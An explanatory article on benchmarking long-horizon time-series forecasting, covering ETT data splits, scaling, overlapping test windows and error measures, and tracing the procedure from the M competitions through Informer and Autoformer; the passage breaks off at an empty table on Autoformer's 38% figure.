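# How Long-Horizon Time-Series Forecasting Is Benchmarked, and Why the Results Are Hard to Compare

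## How a forecasting benchmark turns a model into one number

Long-horizon forecasting means predicting many future values of a time series at once, typically 96 to 720. A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as hourly readings from a power station. Papers also call the task long-term forecasting, long-sequence forecasting, or LTSF. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which pair a public dataset with a fixed way of training on the earlier part of the record and scoring forecasts of the later part. Since 2021 most papers have followed nearly the same procedure. It produces two averages for each dataset and forecast length, the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE), and lower is better for both.

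The differences between models' scores are often small. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) complain in *Seeking SOTA* that leading conferences have accepted new models largely because of decimal-point improvements in MSE. The significance of such an improvement depends on what goes into the average, as a single dataset can show.

### The dataset and its split

*Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset ETTh1 together with a neural network for long forecasts. ETTh1 holds 17,420 rows of hourly readings from an electricity transformer in China, starting in July 2016. It has 7 channels, which are the separate variables of a series: six measures of electrical load and the temperature of the transformer's oil. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Electricity Transformer Temperature*, oil temperature reflects the transformer's condition, and managers who cannot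 predict demand plan for much more than arrives, which wastes electricity and equipment.

The first step is a chronological split, which divides the series by date into three parts. The earliest part is the training data, the only data used to fit the model's parameters. The next is the validation data, used to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. The last is the test data, used to compute the score. A random split would make the model look much too accurate, because neighbouring hours are so similar that almost every test hour would have a near-copy in the training data.

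Zhou and colleagues give the split of ETTh1 as 12, 4 and 4 months. In their public code a month is 30 days of 24 hours. NTT's *Informer (AAAI2021 Best Paper)*, a Japanese walkthrough that reproduces the code with light edits, has the borders as products of exactly those numbers:

- training: 12 × 30 × 24 = 8,640 rows
- validation: 4 × 30 × 24 = 2,880 rows
- test: 4 × 30 × 24 = 2,880 rows

The forecasting-software company Nixtla lists the same sizes in its *Long-Horizon Original Datasets*. They add up to 14,400 rows, so the last 3,020 rows of the file, about four months of data, are in none of the three parts. The test part runs from late October 2017 to late February 2018. The code does not retrain the model on the validation months, so every test forecast is for a date four to eight months after the training data end. Most other datasets in the usual collection are split by percentage, with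 70% of the rows for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

### One scale for all channels

The channels of ETTh1 differ a good deal in size. Their maxima range from about 3 for one of the loads to 46 for the oil temperature, according to NTT's *Electricity Transformer Temperature*. An average of raw squared errors would therefore mostly measure how well a model forecasts the larger channels. To prevent this, the code shifts and scales each channel c by its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

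$$z_{t,c} = \frac{x_{t,c} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here x is the original reading at hour t. The code computes μ and σ from the 8,640 training rows only and applies them to the whole file. Computing them on all rows would leak information about the test period, such as its average level, into training.

The scores stay on this scale. Zhou and colleagues' README for the Informer code (2021) lists an option that converts outputs back to original units, but it is off by default. Papers therefore print a standardised error, meaning an MSE or MAE computed after this shifting and scaling. If the oil temperature had a training standard deviation of 9 degrees, a forecast that missed by 4.5 degrees would have an absolute error of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25. Readers can't convert a published score back to original units, because it combines the errors from all seven channels. The choice of scaling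 also affects results. According to the README, the team updated the results of every method after a change in data scaling, and Informer's scores improved.

### Test windows

A model receives a fixed number of past steps, the look-back window L, and predicts a fixed number of future steps, the horizon H. Both are measured in rows of the dataset rather than hours, so H = 720 is 30 days on ETTh1, which has hourly readings, but 7.5 days on the related dataset ETTm1, which has a reading every 15 minutes. A test window consists of L input steps and the H steps that follow them. Successive windows start one step apart, so on ETTh1 each forecast starts an hour after the previous one.

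A stretch of n rows holds n − L − H + 1 such windows. For the test part, the Informer code starts the stretch L rows early, inside the validation data, so that n = 2,880 + L. The L cancels:

$$W = (2880 + L) - L - H + 1 = 2881 - H$$

That gives 2,785 windows at H = 96 and 2,161 at H = 720, whatever the look-back window. An annotated Chinese walkthrough of the same code, *1. 参数设定模块(main_informer)*, prints the log of an actual run with L = 96 and H = 24, and the log has 2,857 test windows, as the formula requires. (The run scored only 2,848 of them, because the loader discards a final incomplete batch.)

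Test inputs can fairly include validation data, because anyone forecasting at the start of the test period would already have the previous L readings, and the test score doesn't include predictions of validation hours. Later windows can likewise take some or all of their input from earlier test hours, because those hours have passed by the time of the forecast and the model's parameters no longer change. Letting test values influence the parameters or the scaling constants would be cheating.

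The early start makes models easier to compare because they all forecast the same target hours, whatever their look-back window. Without it, the test part would hold 2,881 − L − H windows. At H = 720, that is 2,065 windows for a model with L = 96 and 1,441 for a model with L = 720, and the second model would never have to forecast the first 30 days. The training part has no such extension. It holds 8,641 − L − H windows, so a longer look-back window leaves somewhat fewer examples to learn from.

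### Direct and iterated forecasts

Direct forecasting, one of two ways to produce H future steps, outputs all of them at once. Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models*, write the task in this form, as a single function from an array of L steps by C channels to an array of H steps by C channels. The simplest such function is linear, with each future step of a channel computed as a weighted sum of that channel's past values. With L = 96 and H = 720, this takes a table of 720 × 96 = 69,120 weights. A model that forecasts each channel only from its own past is called channel-independent, and all seven channels can share the one table. A linear model that let every channel influence every other would need 49 such tables, or about 3.4 million weights.

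Iterated forecasting uses a model that predicts a single step. The procedure appends the prediction to the input, drops the oldest value and runs the model again, H times in all. One model then serves every horizon, and if it describes the series correctly, it uses the data efficiently. But because each prediction is fed back as input, small errors in the model can compound. Suppose the right one-step forecast for some standardised series is 0.99 times the current value, and a fitted model uses 0.98. The two forecasts hardly differ one step ahead. After 96 steps, the right multiplier is 0.99 to the power 96, about 0.38, while the model's is about 0.14. A direct model would avoid this compounding by estimating the 96-step multiplier from the data, but it needs separate parameters for every future step and, usually, a separate training run for every H.

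Zhou and colleagues argue that direct forecasting is faster and more accurate than step-by-step forecasting. They tested it by replacing their network's direct output stage with a step-by-step one and forecasting a single channel of ETTh1. At H = 336, or two weeks, the change made little difference: the direct version had an MSE of 0.207 and the step-by-step version 0.201. At H = 480, the step-by-step version's MSE was about twice as high, at 0.392 against 0.198. The test covers only one network and one channel. The choice between direct and step-by-step forecasting also complicates comparisons between architectures. Zhou and colleagues note that Reformer, another network in their tables, kept step-by-step forecasting and did poorly, whereas other networks had the direct output stage. Some of Reformer's deficit may therefore come from feeding its forecasts back in as inputs, and not from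 the part of its design that the comparison was meant to test.

Most models in the later literature forecast directly, and the rest of the procedure is the same for both kinds.

### From errors to a score

Each window now has H × C forecasts and as many true values. The score is the mean over windows, steps and channels:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{W H C} \sum_{w=1}^{W} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left( z_{w,h,c} - \hat{z}_{w,h,c} \right)^2$$

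$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{W H C} \sum_{w=1}^{W} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left| z_{w,h,c} - \hat{z}_{w,h,c} \right|$$

In both, z is the standardised true value of channel c at the h-th step after the input of window w, and ẑ is its forecast. Squaring makes MSE sensitive to large errors. If four forecasts are each off by 1, the MAE and MSE are both 1. If three are perfect and the fourth is off by 4, the MAE is still 1 but the MSE is 4. The two measures can therefore rank a pair of models differently. Zhou and colleagues also train their network to minimise squared error, which is one of the two measures they use to evaluate it.

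The triple sum weights all positions equally. A forecast one hour ahead counts as much as one 30 days ahead, and a load counts as much as the oil temperature, even if a grid operator cares more about one of them. Papers usually repeat the calculation for several horizons. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues still described L = 96 with H = 96, 192, 336 and 720 as the conventional setting, which yields four MSEs and four MAEs per dataset. Many papers then average each set of four.

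### Overlapping windows

At H = 720, the triple sum for ETTh1 has 2,161 × 720 × 7 terms, or nearly 10.9 million, but the test part contains only 2,880 × 7 = 20,160 readings. Windows one step apart share almost all of their target hours, so the same reading is counted many times, each time as the target of a forecast from a different starting point.

Hours in the middle of the test period count more toward the score than hours near either end. At H = 720, the first test hour is a target in only one window, as the step right after the input. The second hour is a target in two windows, and the count rises to 720 at hour 720. It stays there until hour 2,161, then falls back to one at the last hour, which appears only as the final step of the last window. In general, test hour t appears as many times as the smallest of t, H and 2,881 − t. The middle half of the test period therefore carries two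 thirds of the weight at H = 720, so an unusual week in December affects the score more than one in late October. At H = 96 the effect nearly disappears, since 93% of the hours have the full count of 96. This difference in weighting may also contribute when a model's error rises between H = 96 and H = 720, although the greater difficulty of predicting distant steps is the more obvious explanation.

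Overlap matters more for judging how much evidence a score contains. At H = 720, two windows one hour apart share 719 target hours, so a model that forecasts one badly will probably make similar errors on the other. Counting only windows whose targets do not overlap gives a more cautious figure, which for ETTh1 is 2,880 / 720 = 4. The table gives the same count for other datasets in the usual collection. Test sizes come from Nixtla, except for Exchange-Rate, a record of daily exchange rates, where the test size of 1,517 days is 20% of the 7,588 reported by Saqur and colleagues.

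| Dataset | Test rows | Length of 720 steps | Windows at H = 720 | Windows without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 2,880 | 30 days | 2,161 | 4 |
| ETTm1 | 11,520 | 7.5 days | 10,801 | 16 |
| Electricity | 5,260 | 30 days | 4,541 | 7 |
| Traffic | 3,508 | 30 days | 2,789 | 4 |
| Weather | 10,539 | 5 days | 9,820 | 14 |
| Exchange-Rate | 1,517 | 720 daily rows | 798 | 2 |

Extra channels do not make up for having so few separate stretches of time. The 862 road sensors in Traffic all cover the same 146 days, and a holiday or a storm affects many of them at once. Overlapping windows do help average out the effect of where a forecast starts, which four windows alone would not do. But an MSE from two or four separate stretches describes only those stretches, so a small lead is weak evidence that a model would do better in any other period.

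The data loader in Hugging Face's *Electricity Transformer Temperature (ETT) dataset* instead moves forward by H steps at a time, so each hour is a target exactly once. Its test set also begins right after the training data, so it includes the validation months. At H = 24, it produces 240 test windows, while the Informer code produces 2,857. Although both splits are described as 12, 4 and 4 months, scores from the two are not comparable.

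### Why 1.0 is not a baseline

Standardisation gives each channel a variance of 1 on the training data, so always predicting the training average produces an MSE of 1.0 there. The same forecast generally has a different MSE on the test data, so a test MSE of 1.0 is not a reliable marker of that baseline.

Take one channel, and let the forecast always be the training mean μ, which is 0 on the standardised scale. The error at each hour is then (x − μ)/σ. Write m for the mean of the channel over the test period and s² for its variance there. Splitting x − μ into (x − m) + (m − μ) and squaring gives three terms, and the cross term averages to zero because x − m does. What remains is

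$$\text{MSE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{s^2 + (m - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

that is, the test variance plus the squared shift in the mean, divided by the training variance. (For the formula to match the benchmark exactly, m and s² must weight each hour by its number of appearances in the windows.) With several channels the score is the average of this quantity over them. If a test period has the same mean as the training period but half the standard deviation, the constant forecast scores 0.25. If the variance is unchanged and the mean has moved by one training standard deviation, it scores 2.0. Some shift is likely on ETTh1, where the training part covers almost a full year and the test part only autumn and winter. MAE lacks so neat a formula, and 1.0 is no better a landmark there: for a bell-shaped channel, predicting the mean scores about 0.8 even on the training data.

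The size of a published score therefore means little by itself. At H = 720, Zhou and colleagues report an MSE for Informer of 0.406 on electricity consumption, 1.215 on ETTh1 and 3.467 on ETTh2, which comes from a second electrical transformer. These scores don't establish that the network works well on electricity consumption and fails on ETTh2, because they have different denominators and the table includes no constant forecast for comparison.

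A better point of comparison is a naive baseline, a forecast that needs no training, scored on the same windows. One version repeats the last input value for all H steps. Another repeats the last full season, which for hourly data with a daily cycle means the most recent 24 hours. Which one is harder to beat depends on the series. The last value is the obvious baseline for exchange rates, which have no daily or weekly cycle. It would be a poor one for road traffic, because a forecast made at midnight would predict empty roads at every hour for a month.

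## From forecasting competitions to the Informer paper (to early 2021)

Forecasting researchers were comparing methods with naive baselines decades before neural networks were applied to the task. They had also worked out most of the ways to test methods fairly. The benchmark that grew out of the Informer paper kept only some of their practices.

### Rolling origins

A forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecaster may use. In a fixed-origin test, a method makes one forecast from one origin, so the score depends heavily on what happened just afterwards. Rolling-origin evaluation moves the origin forward and repeats the forecast each time, for example by forecasting the coming week every Monday for a year. In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, Tashman (2000) set out the choices that such a test involves: whether to refit the model at each origin or only feed it the new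 data, whether to drop old data as the origin moves, and whether to use one test period or several. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, refitting and several test periods.

The ETTh1 test windows start one hour apart, so they amount to a rolling-origin evaluation with 2,161 origins at H = 720. The Informer code does not follow Tashman's other two recommendations, because it never refits the model and uses a single test period. Tashman also complained that researchers had not formally analysed these choices, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare.

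### The M competitions

The best-known tests of forecasting methods are the M competitions, named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, traces them to a dispute over a 1979 study in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series. Simple methods did well against ARIMA, a family of linear models that statisticians usually fitted by hand, and one critic blamed the analysts' lack of skill. Makridakis and Hibon responded with a competition on 1,001 series, in which other experts made the forecasts. It largely confirmed the earlier result. Complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and the ranking changed with the error measure. The third competition had 3,003 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the fourth, held in 2018, covered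 100,000 series and 61 methods.

Competition organisers usually hide the end of each series and ask for one forecast of it, made from a single origin. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, consider this a weakness. They point out that electricity load has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, so one particular day, week or month is not an appropriate test. The competitions compensated by using many series. The same paper argues that with 100,000 series, it is practically impossible to win by making random choices. ETTh1 instead has thousands of origins, but they cover only one transformer and one four-month period.

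The competitions also scaled errors differently. According to OTexts' *Further reading*, a textbook's guide to the literature, Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in 2006. It divides a method's average error by the average error of a naive baseline on the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{n+h}-\hat{y}_{n+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

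Here y is a reading in original units, ŷ is its forecast, n is the number of training readings and m is the length of a season, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 10, and repeating yesterday's values gives an average error of 2 on the training data. A model with an average error of 3 has a standardised MAE of 0.3 and a MASE of 1.5. Only the MASE shows that the model's errors are larger than those from repeating yesterday's values. The comparison is harsh for horizons longer than one season, because the denominator always compares values just one season apart. M4 ranked point forecasts by an overall weighted average (OWA), according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. The OWA combined MASE with a percentage error.

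Neural networks did poorly in these competitions. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) recounts that all six purely machine-learning entries in M4 did worse than a combination of three simple methods. Yet Makridakis and colleagues say the long success of simple methods ended with M4, because its two best entries learned from many series at once and more sophisticated methods won again in M5 in 2020. Hyndman, writing before the M4 results, attributed the networks' poor results to short series. The longest series in a 2006 competition for neural networks had 126 observations, too few to fit a good network.

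### LSTNet brings in the sensor records

Records from meters and road sensors are far longer. In *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*, Lai, Chang and colleagues (2017) assembled four datasets to test LSTNet, a network that combines short-range filters, a recurrent part and a linear model. The recurrent part reads a series one step at a time and carries a summary forward. Electricity has 26,304 hourly readings for each of 321 customers from 2012 to 2014, and Traffic has 17,544 hourly readings from each of 862 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Exchange-Rate has 7,588 daily rates for each of eight currencies. Solar-Energy records the output of 137 solar plants in Alabama every ten minutes. Lai and colleagues published the raw and processed files.

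Their test differed from the later procedure in almost every other respect. They split each series chronologically into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. The horizons were 3, 6, 12 and 24, but LSTNet predicts only the single value that many steps ahead. A score at horizon 24 therefore covers only the 24th hour, whereas an Informer-style score at H = 24 averages over all 24 hours. Lai and colleagues also had no standard look-back window. For each method that used one, they chose its length on the validation data from the powers of two between 1 and 512.

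They reported a correlation and the root relative squared error (RSE):

$$\text{RSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Both sums run over all channels and test steps, and ȳ is the mean of the test data. On this measure, 1.0 is the score of a baseline that always predicts the test mean, which no forecaster could know in advance. The formula as printed uses one mean for all channels, so large differences in size between customers increase the denominator. This may help explain why LSTNet's RSE is about 0.1 on Electricity and 0.5 on Traffic, where every reading lies between 0 and 1.

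The two versions of LSTNet had the best result in 24 of 32 comparisons. The simplest competitor was an autoregressive model (AR), which forecasts each channel as a linear function of its own past. At 24 steps on Electricity, AR had an RSE of 0.1054, against 0.1007 for the better LSTNet and 0.1295 for a standard recurrent network. On Exchange-Rate, AR was slightly better than LSTNet, with 0.0445 against 0.0449. Lai and colleagues attribute this to exchange rates having no repeating pattern for their network to exploit.

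Researchers soon began to treat the setup as a common benchmark. *Temporal Pattern Attention for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2018) uses the same datasets and horizons, and its RSEs for AR and LSTNet match the earlier ones to four decimal places. Its new model reached an RSE of 0.0444 on Exchange-Rate at 24 steps, with a stated spread of 0.0006. This beat AR by 0.0001, a sixth of the spread.

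### LogTrans and the memory problem

The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, processes a sequence using attention, which compares each step with the other steps and takes a weighted average of them. This lets it use a reading from last week as easily as one from an hour ago. But the number of comparisons and the memory they need grow with the square of the sequence length L.

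Li, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer*, proposed a remedy that later papers call LogTrans. In each layer, the model compares each time step only with itself and with the steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on before it. Stacking several layers still lets information pass from any earlier step to any later one.

Li and colleagues tested LogTrans on the last week of each main dataset in two ways. In the first, the model forecast one day at a time for seven days, receiving each day's true values before forecasting the next. In the second, it forecast all seven days from a single origin, which is 168 steps for hourly data. The network predicts one step at a time in both tests, so even the seven-day forecast is iterated. They scored the forecasts with quantile losses, which assess a range of likely values as well as a central one. The loss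 for the median is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values. On hourly electricity data, LogTrans had a seven-day median loss of 0.070, meaning its absolute errors totalled 7% of consumption. The loss was 0.082 for DeepAR, a recurrent network that makes probabilistic forecasts, and 0.121 for exponential smoothing, a classical method.

None of these results can be compared with LSTNet's, because the measures differ and the datasets, though they share names, contain different data. Li and colleagues' electricity set has 370 customers where LSTNet's has 321, and their traffic set covers 963 lanes and ends in 2008, several years before LSTNet's begins. They trained each model five times and reported the test result of the run that did best on validation data.

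Their most useful experiment separates the effect of sparse attention from that of a longer input. On traffic readings taken every 20 minutes, the memory budget allowed 254 input steps with full attention and 576 with sparse attention. The median losses were 0.161 and 0.150. When Li and colleagues gave full attention 576 steps as well, its loss fell to 0.147. The longer input therefore accounts for the whole gain, and sparse attention helped only by making that input fit within the memory budget. On electricity readings taken every 15 minutes, the three corresponding losses were between 0.082 and 0.084, so the longer input hardly helped.

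### Informer's data, splits and horizons

Zhou and colleagues wanted to forecast much further ahead than most existing methods, which they said aimed at 48 steps or fewer, the same length that M4 had required for its hourly series. In a preliminary test on electrical transformer temperatures, they ran a recurrent network at horizons from 12 hours to 20 days. Beyond 48 steps, its error climbed steeply and its forecasts became slow to compute. An operator planning a transformer's use needs to look weeks ahead, and the public datasets were not collected for that purpose, so Zhou and colleagues gathered two years of transformer data from two counties in China.

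The main experiments covered these datasets:

| Dataset | Channels | Interval | Training / validation / test | Horizons in steps | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 and ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 12 / 4 / 4 months | 24, 48, 168, 336, 720 | 30 days |
| ETTm1 | 7 | 15 minutes | 12 / 4 / 4 months | 24, 48, 96, 288, 672 | 7 days |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 15 / 3 / 4 months | 48, 168, 336, 720, 960 | 40 days |
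| Weather | 12 | 1 hour | 28 / 10 / 10 months | 24, 48, 168, 336, 720 | 30 days |

For most of the hourly data, Informer's horizons are one day, two days, one week, two weeks and 30 days. Autoformer later introduced the now familiar set of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Two of Informer's datasets also differ from the versions of the same name in later tables. Its Electricity dataset covers two years, while LSTNet's covers three. Its Weather dataset consists of hourly American records from 2010 to 2013, while the later one has a reading every ten minutes.

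Zhou and colleagues computed standardised MSE and MAE both for a single target channel per dataset, such as oil temperature, and for all channels together. The two sets of scores differ widely. Informer's MSE on ETTh1 at H = 720 was 0.269 for oil temperature alone and 1.215 averaged over all seven channels.

At the longest horizons, Electricity's four test months fit only three non-overlapping forecasts, and Weather's ten test months fit ten.

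### The input length was not fixed

The Informer paper had no standard look-back window of the kind that readers of later papers may expect. According to the appendix, Zhou and colleagues chose the input length of the recurrent baselines from {24, 48, 96, 168, 336, 720} for the hourly datasets and from {24, 48, 96, 192, 288, 672} for ETTm1. Informer had the same options plus 480. They also tuned the length of the recent slice of input that Informer's decoder, the part that produces the forecast, receives as a starting point. The main tables do not list the chosen lengths, so two scores in the same row may come from models given very different amounts of history.

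This matters because input length affected accuracy in the paper's own experiments. When one version of the network forecast oil temperature on ETTh1 with H = 336, its MSE was 0.249 with 336 input steps and 0.186, a quarter lower, with 1,200. The improvement was uneven, since 480 steps did better than 720. At a short horizon of 48 steps, a moderately longer input made the forecasts worse, and only a much longer one improved them.

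According to the appendix, every score is an average over five runs, and Zhou and colleagues shifted the selection of training and validation data along time in each run. Later papers rarely did this. Such shifting can show whether a result depends on one particular training period, but the tables print only the averages, not the spread. The appendix also gives a validation share of 10%, which matches none of the splits that the paper states in months. In the public code, the borders for ETTh1 are fixed across runs, so rerunning the code does not repeat the published procedure.

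### One graphics card

Zhou and colleagues ran every model on a single Nvidia V100 with 32 GB of memory. They limited the main experiments to settings in which every method, including a Transformer with full attention, would fit in that memory. At L = 720, full attention makes 720 × 720 = 518,400 comparisons. With 8 parallel sets of comparisons and a batch of 32 windows, the results for one layer take up about 0.5 GB, and training has to keep the results for several layers in memory at once. At L = 2,880, the results would take up 8.5 GB per layer.

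Informer's design follows from this constraint. Its attention mechanism estimates which input steps attend strongly to particular other steps and computes full comparisons only for those. It keeps 5 ln L of the L steps, or about 33 of 720, and gives the rest a plain average. The network halves the sequence length between layers, and the decoder produces the whole forecast in one pass.

To see what the sparse attention was worth, Zhou and colleagues shrank the network and the batch until longer inputs fitted. They then forecast the oil temperature of ETTh1 with each type of attention:

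| Horizon | Input steps | MSE, sparse attention | MSE, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 336 | 0.249 | 0.241 |
| 336 | 720 | 0.225 | 0.214 |
| 336 | 1,440 | 0.216 | out of memory |
| 720 | 720 | 0.271 | 0.259 |
| 720 | 1,440 | 0.261 | out of memory |
| 720 | 2,880 | 0.257 | out of memory |

The Informer paper concludes that sparse attention performs better than its counterparts, but full attention had the lower error in every comparison at equal input length. Sparse attention needed twice the input to nearly match full attention at H = 336, and four times the input to achieve an error 0.002 lower at H = 720. As with LogTrans, the benefit was access to a longer history on limited hardware, and here it was small.

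### The results and the baselines

The main tables count how often each method wins, meaning it has the lowest error. Five datasets, five horizons and two error measures give 50 comparisons each for a single channel and for all channels. For a single channel, Informer won 32, its variant with full attention 12 and DeepAR 6. For all channels, Informer won 33, the full-attention variant 14, LSTNet 2 and LogTrans 1.

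The other baselines were Reformer, another Transformer whose attention needs less computation, and LSTMa, a recurrent network with attention. The single-channel comparison also included ARIMA and Prophet, a program that fits a trend and seasonal curves. Zhou and colleagues gave LogTrans their own one-pass decoder but had the recurrent networks forecast step by step, and later critics criticized the comparison for this difference.

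The reported reductions in MSE are large, and they grow with the horizon:

| Setting | Baselines | H = 168 | H = 336 | H = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | LSTMa | 26.8% | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| One channel | DeepAR, ARIMA and Prophet, on average | 49.3% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| All channels | LSTMa and LSTNet, on average | 26.6% | 28.2% | 34.3% |

The size of Informer's improvements depends a good deal on the baseline. For oil temperature on ETTh1 at H = 720, Informer's MSE of 0.269 was 61% below LSTMa's 0.683 but only 1.5% below the 0.273 of LogTrans, which used the same decoder. For one customer's electricity use, DeepAR was clearly better up to H = 336, with an MSE of 0.315 against Informer's 0.447 at H = 168. Informer did not take the lead until H = 720, where the margin was narrow.

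Some of the classical baselines seem to have failed. On ETTh2, ARIMA had an MSE of 3.554 at H = 24 but an MAE of 0.445, which requires a few very large errors. At H = 720, its MSE fell to 2.878 even though its MAE more than doubled. A statistician would probably have checked these fits before using them as baselines. The apparent failures make the average reduction against the three single-channel baselines less meaningful.

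Zhou and colleagues included no naive baseline in either table. The all-channel table, which became the template for later papers, had no classical method, not even the plain autoregression that had nearly matched LSTNet on Electricity.

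## Autoformer fixes the input length and the horizons (2021 to 2022)

Several settings of what researchers often call the "Informer-style" procedure come from a later paper, *Autoformer* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021). *Autoformer* introduced another Transformer for long forecasts and tested it with one look-back window and four horizons. Every model in its main table received the same number of past steps, whereas the main Informer tables had compared methods that received different amounts of history.

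### One look-back window, four horizons

Wu and colleagues used L = 96 and H = 96, 192, 336 and 720 for five of the six datasets. For the sixth, ILI, they used L = 36 and H = 24, 36, 48 and 60. ILI has only 966 rows of weekly US data on patients with influenza-like illness, from 2002 to 2021. They split the electricity transformer data 6:2:2 and the other datasets 7:1:2, trained each model three times and reported the mean. The dataset labelled "ETT" in their main table is ETTm2, which contains data from the second transformer at 15-minute intervals.

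The same step counts cover very different lengths of time:

| Dataset | Channels | Interval | Look-back window | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 24 hours | 7.5 days |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 4 days | 4 days | 30 days |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 4 days | 4 days | 30 days |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 16 hours | 5 days |
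| Exchange-Rate | 8 | 1 day | 96 daily rows | 96 daily rows | 720 daily rows |
| ILI | 7 | 1 week | 36 weeks | 24 weeks | 60 weeks |

A single input never covers a full day of Weather, a full week of Traffic or a full year of influenza. Researchers later disputed whether that is a fair test. In the accompanying *Supplementary Materials*, Wu and colleagues varied L at H = 336 and found that 96 was not always the best length. On ETTm2, longer inputs made Autoformer steadily worse, with an MSE of 0.339 at L = 96 and 0.419 at L = 720. On Electricity, going from 96 to 192 steps cut the MSE from 0.231 to 0.200. They concluded that users should tune the input length for each dataset.

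*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026), a critique of the benchmark, mistakenly credits the full set of horizons (96, 192, 336 and 720) to Informer. Of these, Informer used only 336 and 720 for hourly data. It used 96 only for ETTm1 and did not use 192 at all. The critique correctly traces the rest of the procedure to Informer, including the ETT data and the practice of averaging MSE and MAE over windows one step apart.

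The Autoformer paper still used Informer's horizons for a fuller comparison on all four ETT datasets. On ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, Wu and colleagues compared their own scores at L = 96 with the scores Zhou and colleagues had published for the older models. Those published scores came from tuned input lengths.

### Autoformer's results

Autoformer differs from earlier Transformers in two ways. It uses a moving average at several points in the network to separate a slow trend from faster movements. It also replaces attention between single time steps with a mechanism that finds the delays at which a series most resembles itself, such as 24 hours, and averages copies of the series shifted by those delays.

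The comparison was better controlled than Informer's in one respect, because Wu and colleagues gave every Transformer two encoder layers, one decoder layer and Informer's one-pass output. Reformer, which had forecast step by step and done poorly in Informer's tables, now had the lowest MSE among Autoformer's competitors in 5 of 24 comparisons. The datasets had also changed, but the result fits the suspicion that step-by-step forecasting caused much of Reformer's earlier poor results.

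Autoformer had the lowest MSE in all 24 comparisons and the lowest MAE in 21; the other three were on Traffic. Most of its leads are much larger than the variation between training runs. On Exchange-Rate at H = 720, however, Autoformer's MSE was 1.447 with a standard deviation of 0.084, and Reformer's was 1.510 with a standard deviation of 0.071, so three runs aren't enough to show which model is better.

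Autoformer's accuracy also depends on a constant c, which controls how many delays the network uses. On Traffic at H = 336, its MSE was 0.706 with c = 1 and 0.619 with c = 3, while the best competitor's was 0.733. Most of Autoformer's lead on that dataset therefore comes from the choice of c.

### Two datasets called Weather

"Weather" in the Informer paper and "Weather" in nearly every later table are different datasets.

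| | Informer's Weather | Autoformer's Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Place | nearly 1,600 locations in the United States | one site in Jena, Germany |
| Period | 2010 to 2013 | 2020 |
| Interval | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Channels | 12 | 21 |
| Split | 28 / 10 / 10 months | 7:1:2 |
| Length of 336 steps | 14 days | 56 hours |
| Informer's MSE at H = 336 | 0.702 | 0.578 |
| Informer's MSE at H = 720 | 0.831 | 1.059 |

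Informer's score is lower on the German data at H = 336 and higher at H = 720. We can't learn anything about the network from either difference, because the place, the channels, the scaling and the time span of the forecast all changed together. A survey that took the H = 336 "Weather" score from each paper would compare a two-week forecast with one of just over two days.

The newer dataset also covers a much shorter period. Under a 7:1:2 split, the training data run from January to mid-September 2020 and the test data cover the last 73 days of the year, so models forecast November and December without having trained on either month.

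### Two readings of the ETT split

The ratio 6:2:2 is a correct summary of Informer's 12, 4 and 4 months. It is also an ambiguous one, because Informer's months leave out the last 3,020 rows of ETTh1. A reader who has only the ratio will probably apply it to the whole file of 17,420 rows:

$$0.6 \times 17{,}420 = 10{,}452 \qquad 0.2 \times 17{,}420 = 3{,}484$$

The two readings give quite different tests:

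| | 12 / 4 / 4 months | 6:2:2 of all rows |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 8,640 | 10,452 |
| Validation rows | 2,880 | 3,484 |
| Test rows | 2,880 | 3,484 |
| Test period | late October 2017 to late February 2018 | early February to late June 2018 |
| Test windows at H = 96 | 2,785 | 3,389 |

Two papers could both report a 6:2:2 split of ETTh1 and share only 464 hours of test data, or about 19 days. One test period covers mostly autumn and winter, while the other covers late winter, spring and early summer. The scaling also differs, since it depends on the training rows.

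The number of test windows in a program's log shows which split it used. Papers' descriptions of the split are less reliable. The 2022 paper on FEDformer, a successor to Autoformer, reports a 7:1:2 split for all its datasets, including ETT, but its main table repeats Autoformer's ETTm2 scores as if the split were the same.

### How six reductions became 38%

The Autoformer abstract reports a 38% relative improvement on six benchmarks. The figure comes from one horizon per dataset, at which Wu and colleagues compared Autoformer with the best of its competitors:

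| Dataset | Horizon | Best competitor's MSE | Autoformer's MSE | Reduction as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
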